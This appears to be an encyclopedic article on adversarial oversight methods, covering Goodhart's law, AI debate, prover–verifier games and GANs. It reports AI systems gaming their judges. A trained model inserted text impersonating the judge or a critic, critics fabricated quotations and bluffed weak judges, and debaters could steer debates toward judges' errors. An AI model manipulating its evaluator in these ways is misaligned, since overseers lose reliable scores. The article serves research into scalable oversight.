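# Using competing AI systems to expose each other's exploits: when adversarial optimization helps oversight and when it misleads the judge

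## How measures fail under an adversary and what a second optimizer changes

Adversarial oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems in which developers use one system to find errors in another's work. Researchers devised these methods mainly for tasks that have no answer key. A computer can score a program by running its tests, but a summary of a long report or a plan for a research project needs a human or machine judge, and judges make mistakes. A system trained for long enough on a judge's scores tends to learn to exploit those mistakes. Debate between models, prover–verifier games, generator–discriminator training and red-team models all add a second system that is rewarded for finding the first one's errors. Supporters expect this competition to expose the errors, while sceptics expect the second system to learn to fool the judge too, so that errors appear elsewhere.

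A judge's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the overseer wants. An *exploit* is an output that scores well because of an error in the evaluator. In *reward hacking*, a system learns exploits during training, so its reward rises while real quality stalls or falls. How soon this happens depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how hard selection or training pushes the system towards higher scores. To detect reward hacking, an experimenter needs the *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the judge, which is why so much of the research uses mathematics and code.

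### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

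Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms behind the law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper*, illustrates each with basketball. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for noise that raised it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player who is 6'3". In *extremal* Goodhart, very high scores occur only under unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. *Causal* Goodhart is the mistake of changing a proxy that does not cause the goal, as when someone takes up basketball to grow taller. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with other goals acts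 so as to score well, and the score stops tracking what the overseer wanted. For example, aspiring players might lie about their height.

A measure with only random error is often still usable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the score as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the harm is slight. If it has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, so that enormous overestimates are rare but not vanishingly rare, then the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and selecting more strongly for a high score makes the outcome worse. An exploit resembles one of these enormous overestimates, and an adversary searches for them.

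Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the agent anticipates the overseer's choice. Suppose the overseer selects on G + X, where G is the true goal and X is an irrelevant factor, and the agent can shape the options beforehand. The agent then favours options that combine a high X with something it wants. X may be unrelated to the agent's goal across all options, but it tends to be high among those the overseer selects, so the overseer ends up selecting for the agent's goal. In the second, the overseer creates the problem by offering an incentive. This is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Formally, the agent's goal changes from G<sub>A</sub> to G<sub>A</sub> + M, where M is the overseer's metric. Training a model on a judge's score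 has much the same effect on the model.

In a later post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim describes an opponent who picks the cases on which the victim's model of the world performs badly, the way a chess engine picks the openings its rival plays worst. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use. It also objects that the term refers to agents while the other variants refer to statistics, though its author partly withdraws this point.

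The complaint about agents has some force for trained models, because a model can manipulate a judge whether or not it wants anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) defined adversarial Goodhart as a policy actively manipulating the proxy, but set it aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to do this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found such manipulation in a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on competition-style mathematics by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model began to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. These remarks added nothing to the mathematics and could only influence the judge. They appeared in about 90% of cases when training was 30%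 complete, and in almost all by 60%.

### Proposer, critic and judge

The *proposer* is the system that gives the answer under evaluation; some papers call it the generator or the prover. The *critic* earns reward for showing that the proposer's answer is wrong. The *judge*, a human or a model, gives the verdict that sets both players' rewards. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge votes eight times on each answer. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always sum to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game is strategically equivalent to a *zero-sum game*. The same model plays both parts, so it trains against copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. Other designs are less adversarial. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the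 proposer, and both can win or both can lose.

Write J(*a*) for the score the judge gives answer *a* on its own, and J(*a*, *c*) for the score after the judge has also read critique *c*. Adding a critic changes what training selects:

- without a critic, the answer *a* that maximizes J(*a*);
- with a critic, the answer *a* that maximizes min<sub>*c*</sub> J(*a*, *c*), the lowest score that any critique can bring it down to.

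*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, published by the research group Arcadia Alignment in 2026, uses this max-min form directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already given a version with yes/no verdicts. For a question *q* and a judge H, a single player needs only some *x* that the judge accepts: ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*). Against an opponent, the player needs an *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*: ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*). Irving, Christiano and Amodei matched the one-player formula to ordinary reinforcement learning, and training against the judge alone has been the natural baseline ever since.

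If the critic can always make a harmless comment that leaves the score unchanged, the strongest critique never raises a score. The critic's whole effect therefore comes from lowering some scores more than others. The design helps when correct answers still score higher than incorrect ones after the strongest attack on each. If the optimizer is perfect, one correct answer that outscores every incorrect one is enough. But the minimum is taken over all critiques, whether or not they are true, so a dishonest critique counts as much as an honest one that lowers the score by the same amount.

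### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a judge compares a sound answer with a polished but flawed one. On its own, the judge prefers the flawed answer. A critic then attacks both.

| Situation | Sound answer | Flawed answer | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7 | 0.9 | flawed |
| Critic exposes the real flaw | 0.6 | 0.3 | sound |
| Critic misses the flaw | 0.6 | 0.85 | flawed |
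| Critic's bluff against the sound answer works | 0.2 | 0.3 | flawed |

The flawed answer starts 0.2 ahead, so the critic has to lower its score by over 0.2 more than it lowers the sound answer's. When the critic exposes the flaw and has little to say against the sound answer, the flawed answer loses 0.6 and the sound one loses 0.1, which is enough to reverse their order. When the critic misses the flaw, the flawed answer loses only 0.05 and stays ahead. If the judge has missed the flaw as well, this is a *shared blind spot*, an error that the proposer can exploit and that neither critic nor judge notices. When the critic bluffs, the flawed answer still loses 0.6, but the sound one loses 0.5 to a baseless objection, and the 0.1 difference is too small to change the order. This is *judge hacking*, the form of reward hacking in which any player, including the critic, wins by exploiting the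 judge's errors.

Each of these outcomes has a counterpart in real transcripts. One of Arcadia Alignment's coding problems asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer's program used a formula that fit the sample case but was wrong in general. In a weak critique, the critic tried some small trees, miscalculated, and reported that the formula kept matching; the judge gave the program a 0.59 chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, for which the program returns 6, and said the true answer was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5 (one step to reach the first tip, then four on average to reach the other), so the critic correctly rejected the program but made an arithmetic error that the judge let pass.

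On another coding problem, even the strongest sampled critique gave no input that made the program fail. The critic bluffed when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely fabricated quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge.

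### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdicts match the ground truth. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer's answers are correct. A developer who intends to deploy the proposer cares mostly about proposer accuracy. Higher judge accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for higher proposer accuracy, because training depends on how the judge's scores rank the answers.

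Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a harsh critique a judge scores every sound answer 0.4 and every flawed one 0.2. If it accepts only answers above 0.5, it rejects everything and is wrong about every sound answer. But it still ranks every sound answer above every flawed one, so training on its scores still pushes the proposer towards sound answers. Now suppose a different judge is right about 99 ordinary answers in 100 but gives its highest score to one unusual kind of nonsense. Its accuracy looks excellent until a proposer under enough optimization pressure learns to produce that nonsense.

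Experiments provide evidence for both kinds of separation. Kenton and colleagues instructed both players to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in a run with ordinary instructions. Arcadia Alignment found the opposite problem using *best-of-N*, a stand-in for training that takes less compute and works by sampling N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. On a set of coding problems, when the group selected programs on the judge's score alone, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

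Best-of-N also makes optimization pressure easy to quantify. If N answers are drawn with replacement from a pool of P, the answer ranked *r*-th from the bottom has a chance of (*r*/P)<sup>N</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/P)<sup>N</sup> of being kept. In a pool of 50, the top answer's chance rises from 2% with one draw to about 18% with ten and about 33% with twenty, whether or not that answer is right.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even when a scorer ranks every output correctly, a model trained on its scores can learn arbitrarily slowly if the outputs it is likely to produce get nearly equal scores. A critic that drove every answer's score close to zero could presumably slow learning in this way without changing the ranking.

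The direction of the judge's errors also matters. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly accepting an answer does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting one, because acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejection only withholds a reward. That seems right as long as the rejected sound answers still score above the flawed ones. In the table's bluff case, the judge wrongly rejects the sound answer, so the flawed one scores higher and wins.

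### Equilibria and the limits of perfect play

The max-min formula assumes that players find their best moves. Such play might settle at an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a judge that ignores its adviser entirely. Neither side can establish useful communication by itself, so the judge keeps ignoring the adviser.

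A *Stackelberg equilibrium* adds an order of play, in which one player commits first, knowing that the other will respond optimally. The max-min formula follows this order because the proposer commits to an answer and the critic then attacks it. If the critic instead had to publish one objection before seeing the answer, the proposer could pick an answer to which the objection did not apply, and could never do worse than under the original order.

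A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger condition than either kind of equilibrium. If honesty were dominant, it would be the proposer's best strategy even against an incompetent critic. The max-min condition guarantees only that honesty is best against a critic that finds the strongest attacks, so a proposer facing a weaker critic may do better by being dishonest.

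Training may not reach such play. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a proposer and a critic with opposed losses, which add up to T over T rounds. If both players know how the judge decides, the proposer's best strategy is to give the true answer every time. Trained systems have to learn the judge's rule from its verdicts, and they can fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that opposed players cannot learn at all, although two cooperating players learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

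Errors by the judge make the learning problem harder still. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant *d* above one, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is faultless, but *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, *k* bad labels add about *k* mistakes plus lower-order terms. These worst-case constructions show that a small error rate in judging can become a large one in learning, but not how often this happens in practice.

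### Fixed judges and trained judges

So far we have assumed that the judge J stays fixed while the players improve. Kenton and colleagues also kept the judge fixed in their experiment, as is usual in debate. An exploit that works against a fixed judge at the start of training will still work at the end, unless the critic learns to counter it.

Other designs also train the judge, then called a *verifier*, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so J changes in response to what the proposer tries. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) fits debate and prover–verifier games into a single framework, in which a trusted but limited verifier exchanges messages with stronger, untrusted provers. The framework defines success by two guarantees. *Completeness* means that, with a suitable prover, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>. *Soundness*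 means that the verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>, whichever prover argues for it. The two error allowances, ε<sub>c</sub> and ε<sub>s</sub>, must sum to less than one.

When the verifier is trained, the designer can choose whether the verifier or the prover commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if the verifier commits first, before the problem appears, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative, and the guarantee no longer holds. A trained verifier also needs something to learn from, and Hammond and Adam-Day assume a set of correctly labeled examples, which designs with a fixed judge try to do without.

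## The case for debate before a fixed judge

Debate relies on people's ability to recognize good work they often couldn't have produced themselves, such as a gymnast's graceful flip. Other work looks good but has a flaw that the judge would see only if someone pointed it out. That criticism may also be flawed, so the judge may need help evaluating it, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this had looked to him like a ridiculous pile of modules, each explaining the one before. He changed his mind because of the Go program AlphaGo. If each module is rewarded for finding flaws in the previous one's output, the pile becomes a zero-sum game, and machine learning was turning out to be very good at those games.

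### The 2018 game

The simplest version of the game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever told the most useful truth.
5. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each player to win as often as possible.

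Each player is both proposer and critic, and neither has to defend a falsehood. Self-play keeps the players equally skilled, and each improvement by one makes the other's task harder. After training, developers can stop the game at step 2 and use the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement. The debate ends when one player resigns because they can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind.

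The players follow one line through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. A player who switches lines loses. If Alice abandoned Alaska for Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The single line is evidence about the whole tree only if both players choose their best move each time. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game learns something about which is stronger, even without being able to assess the moves.

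The proposal depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models are about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

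Some of Irving and colleagues' evidence comes from a game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. The players can say anything, and each can reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be genuine. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. The liar has to make each new lie fit the facts around it, while the honest player only has to describe the picture. One pixel is usually enough, because a player who hears a false claim about a pixel can reveal that pixel and win. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win, even though the researchers usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar time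 to think.

A revealed pixel shows the judge only its colour. The judge has to infer whether a green pixel belongs to a cat's eye or to a lawn, and one who knows little about cats may get it wrong.

### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in English, so Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen nonblack pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. They then froze the judges, because training them alongside the players would have required the correct digit during the debate.

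The players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing genuine nonblack pixels, and the judge then compared its scores for the two digits. Both players had full access to the judge and chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which here tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. The experiment therefore tested how a fixed judge performs under near-perfect play, but not whether training produces such play.

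In the main version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start. The search tried all nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any of them worked. Another version was harder for the honest player because the liar made no commitment and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, liar commits |
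|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The version without commitment is the closest comparison with the judge alone, because in both cases the judge chooses among ten digits. With six pixels, debate without commitment raises the judge's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and commitment adds another 14.5. Once the liar has committed to "6", the honest player can look for pixels that distinguish this 5 from a 6. In one of OpenAI's examples, the liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve of a 5 to suggest a 6, and the honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank.

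The liar still won on 11.1% of images. The judge's errors were scattered across the digits when the pixels were random, but concentrated on 8 and 9 when a liar chose half of them. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rule that players could reveal only nonblack pixels, which kept an honest player from correcting the judge by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

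### What two opposed players let a judge check

Irving and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a weak judge could supervise much stronger players. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, but they give the players unlimited computing power. Which questions the judge can decide then depends on who is helping it.

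A judge alone can decide the problems in the class P, such as whether a number is prime. With one advocate, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, an advocate can prove that a giant sudoku has a solution by filling it in. With two opposing advocates who both play perfectly, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

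The extra power comes from alternating moves. Alice has a winning strategy if she can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on, until the judge accepts. In symbols this is ∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … H(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …), which extends the two-move formula to any number of rounds. A computer can evaluate the formula by trying every line of play in turn. This may take exponential time, but the computer needs to store only the current line, so polynomial memory is enough.

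Conversely, players can turn any PSPACE problem into a debate. A program with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so it can run for about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps before it repeats itself. Alice claims a result and states what the memory contained halfway through the run. If the result is false, her claim about at least one half of the run is wrong, and Bob picks a half to dispute. Alice then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After about *n* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

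Counting primes works the same way. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice says there are two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 8 to 11. She says there is one in the pair 8 and 9 and one in the pair 10 and 11, and Bob disputes the first pair. She then has to say that 9 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 3. Whenever Alice splits a false total, at least one of the parts must be false. If she had said six and split it correctly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

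*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, an abstract model of computation. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, such systems could be limited by the models and their training rather than by the quality of supervision.

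The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge that suits each problem and never makes a mistake. Developers who rely on human judges can't tailor them to each problem or prevent all their mistakes.

### Cross-examination

In the prime example, the judge follows every round. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They call the minimum number of bits the judge must read the *debate query complexity*. Their main technique is *cross-examination*, in which one player writes out a whole computation and the other points to one alleged error.

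Suppose a circuit has four gates and inputs *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. The last gate outputs 1, but Alice wants the judge to believe the output is 0. She has to write down a value for every gate.

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice writes | Does her value follow from the gate's inputs as she gives them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* AND *b* | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | *c* OR *d* | 1 | 0 | no |
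| 3 | gate 1 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | gate 3 OR *c* | 1 | 0 | yes |

Three of Alice's four values are false, but only the one for gate 2 breaks its gate's rule, so Bob points to it. The judge reads five bits: two for Bob's pointer, which picks one of four gates, one for Alice's value at gate 2, and one each for the inputs *c* and *d*. Alice wrote 0, but 0 OR 1 is 1, so she loses. She could have put the mistake at gate 3 or gate 4 instead, but she had to make one somewhere, because the output is correct if every gate follows its rule. If the true output had been 0, an honest Alice would have written a table with no errors for Bob to point to.

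For a circuit this small, the judge would do better to read the four inputs and work out the answer. Debate saves the judge work on larger circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a circuit with *s* gates needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 queries. That is at most 23 queries for a circuit with about a million gates, and 33 for one with about a billion.

They then apply the technique to the judge. Any PSPACE problem has a debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. After that debate, Alice writes out every step of the judge's computation, and Bob points to one. The judge checks only that step, so it makes O(log *n*) queries (at most a constant multiple of log *n*) for an input of *n* bits.

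The converse also holds. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can consult only about 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> different places across all possible debates. If *ℓ* is a constant multiple of log *n*, this number is polynomial in *n*. The players can then skip the rounds that the judge never consults, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. The problems with O(log *n*) query complexity are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-sized hint for each input length.

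No protocol can do much better, since a function that depends on all *n* input bits needs at least log *n* queries. Letting the judge choose queries at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers that bound by only three queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, for which they say about 20 queries suffice no matter how complex the problem is. That seems too optimistic because it leaves out the constant. If the original judge's computation needs a circuit of size *n*<sup>3</sup>, the bound is about 63 queries, which is still tiny compared with a million.

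The judge can do so little work only if the players are all-powerful. Alice has to evaluate every gate, and Bob has to find one bad gate among perhaps a billion. Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol for players with limited computing power, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, but it covers only problems that can be split into parts without becoming too sensitive to small errors. Current models play far from perfectly. In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI risk, that models' arguments lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. He also said that no method of this kind has yet been proven to work at scale, even in a toy model of superintelligence.

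### From circuits to human judgment

Cross-examination has a natural counterpart for human judges. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute until the judge has to decide whether one sentence follows from three others, all about objects called free functors. The judge can see whether the inference is valid without knowing what a free functor is. If Alice loses, she can't move on to another lemma, because she committed to where the *first* mistake was.

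Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. A player might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, and the opponent might miss it. A judge might follow any three consecutive statements in a hundred-statement debate but not the whole debate.

Many arguments also don't have the structure of a proof. A forecast or a medical recommendation might combine twenty weak pieces of evidence. One player can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the pieces combine by a simple rule such as addition, as the counts of primes do. It is much less clear how to combine correlated pieces, such as five studies that share a bias and so count for little more than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Irving, still treats this problem as unsolved and warns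 that debate may fail on hard-to-judge research tasks because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

The length of the debate also matters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debates in which the players can reveal only elementary facts about the world. If they have time to make every relevant argument, the truth wins. For some classes of question, the truth is approximately favoured even in much shorter debates. But for other questions, a player does better by stalling, confusing the judge or exploiting the judge's biases.

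### Static objectives and adapting opponents

A broader argument for debate concerns training and doesn't assume perfect players. It holds that Goodhart's law applies to static objectives, which a system can keep searching for weaknesses. In a game, the objective is to beat an opponent that is also learning. An exploit stops working once the opponent learns to counter it, so the system has to learn something that works more generally. The opponent needn't improve steadily as long as it keeps finding new counterexamples. If this is right, any good method for overseeing stronger systems will need more than one player. Kenton and colleagues similarly hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. They propose debate as one way to prevent it.

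John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, doubts that an adversary has much to do with Goodhart's law. He argues that in ordinary cases nobody is choosing inputs to fool the system. The system itself chooses an input to maximize something, and may choose one that its model gets wrong. His "game" is therefore a benchmark for one program rather than a contest between two. The program receives labeled examples of an unknown function, which represents what its operator wants, and must choose the input it predicts has the highest value. Its score is its *regret*, the gap between the function's true maximum and its value at the chosen input. In harder versions, most inputs have negative values and the program can abstain for a score of zero; some labels are wrong; or the program must choose from a region with few or no examples.

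The objective in Maxwell's benchmark is static, but a program can still do well by abstaining when in doubt or by staying close to examples it has seen. A second player is therefore not the only possible defence against Goodhart's law, though the benchmark assumes some labeled examples of what the operator wants.

Another of his examples helps explain why a second player might be useful. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the more accurate one is right about ten times in eleven, so searching for disagreements is an efficient way to find the weaker model's errors. But in self-play the debaters are copies of one model, so their errors are strongly related. And when they disagree, the judge still has to work out which is right.

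The fixed judge also weakens the argument from static objectives, because the function J that scores the exchange stays the same while the critic adapts. If the critic is perfect, an answer's score is min<sub>*c*</sub> J(*a*, *c*), which is as static throughout training as J(*a*) was. Debate therefore replaces one static proxy with another. The new proxy is better wherever an honest reply would correct the judge. But it keeps every error that no reply would correct, like the false 8s and 9s in the MNIST experiment, and it adds errors that only a critic can exploit, such as being swayed by the bluster that Kenton and colleagues found in their critic's objections.

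While the critic is still learning, the proposer's objective changes, which may keep the proposer from settling on an exploit that can be rebutted. This benefit could be temporary. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a player that starts lying again.

"AI Safety via Debate" suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate, but it leaves open whether people are above that threshold. Its main concern is *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind, particularly if the rebuttal uses premises that both debaters accept and the judge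 doesn't. The paper suggests taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably.

Voting helps with random errors but not with errors that most judges share. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to handle shared errors by changing the rules of debate. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then change the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

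It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and they could steer almost every debate into that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then be very weak evidence of accuracy on the questions that decide debates.

The rule can also make true claims impossible to defend. A reader of the post gave the example of a debate over whether a particular computer program ever halts. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on that program, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his allowance. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. Part of the reply was that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it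 slightly. This would base the allowance on how much error the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

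## The case for training the evaluator against an adversary

Debate leaves the judge's errors in place and relies on an opponent to stop anyone from exploiting them. Another approach is to train the evaluator not to make those errors. When a proposer finds an exploit, developers label it as wrong, add it to the evaluator's training data and retrain the evaluator, so the proposer has to look for a new one. Optimization pressure helps here because a proposer trained on an evaluator's scores tends to find the easiest exploits first, and those are the ones most worth fixing. Supporters hope that after enough rounds, the remaining exploits will be harder to find than correct answers.

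### Generators and discriminators

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator receives a sample from either a real dataset or the generator and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The discriminator acts as both critic and judge. No one has to label its training samples, because the training program tracks where each one came from.

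The two networks play a zero-sum game:

min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> E<sub>*x* from data</sub>[log D(*x*)] + E<sub>*z*</sub>[log(1 − D(G(*z*)))]

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near one, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near zero. The discriminator maximizes the sum and the generator minimizes it.

Suppose the generator is fixed and a sample has probability *p* in the real data and *q* under the generator. The discriminator's best output D for that sample maximizes *p* log D + *q* log(1 − D). The derivative is zero when *p*/D = *q*/(1 − D), so D = *p*/(*p* + *q*). The discriminator therefore learns how *p* compares with *q*, although *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that the model has direct access to neither.

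Suppose a dataset contains many solutions to one problem, and 80% are correct while 20% make the same mistake. A generator makes the mistake half the time. The optimal discriminator scores correct solutions at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and mistaken ones at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, so the generator gains by making the mistake less often. But if it stops making the mistake altogether, correct solutions score 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.44, and a mistaken one would score 0.2/0.2, or 1. Training then pushes the generator to start making the mistake again. It settles at a mistake rate of 20%, where both kinds of solution score 0.5.

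Goodfellow and colleagues prove the general result that, with an optimal discriminator, the value of the game is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *p* and *q*. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best by matching the data distribution exactly. If both players have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small change to the generator, training converges to this solution.

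This guarantees that the output resembles the data, including its mistakes, so the output is guaranteed to be true only if everything in the data is. The finished discriminator is also useless as an evaluator, because it returns one half for every sample.

### Cycling, collapse and discriminators that teach nothing

The proof assumes that training can adjust the generator's probabilities directly. Real generators are neural networks, so training adjusts their weights instead, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold in that case.

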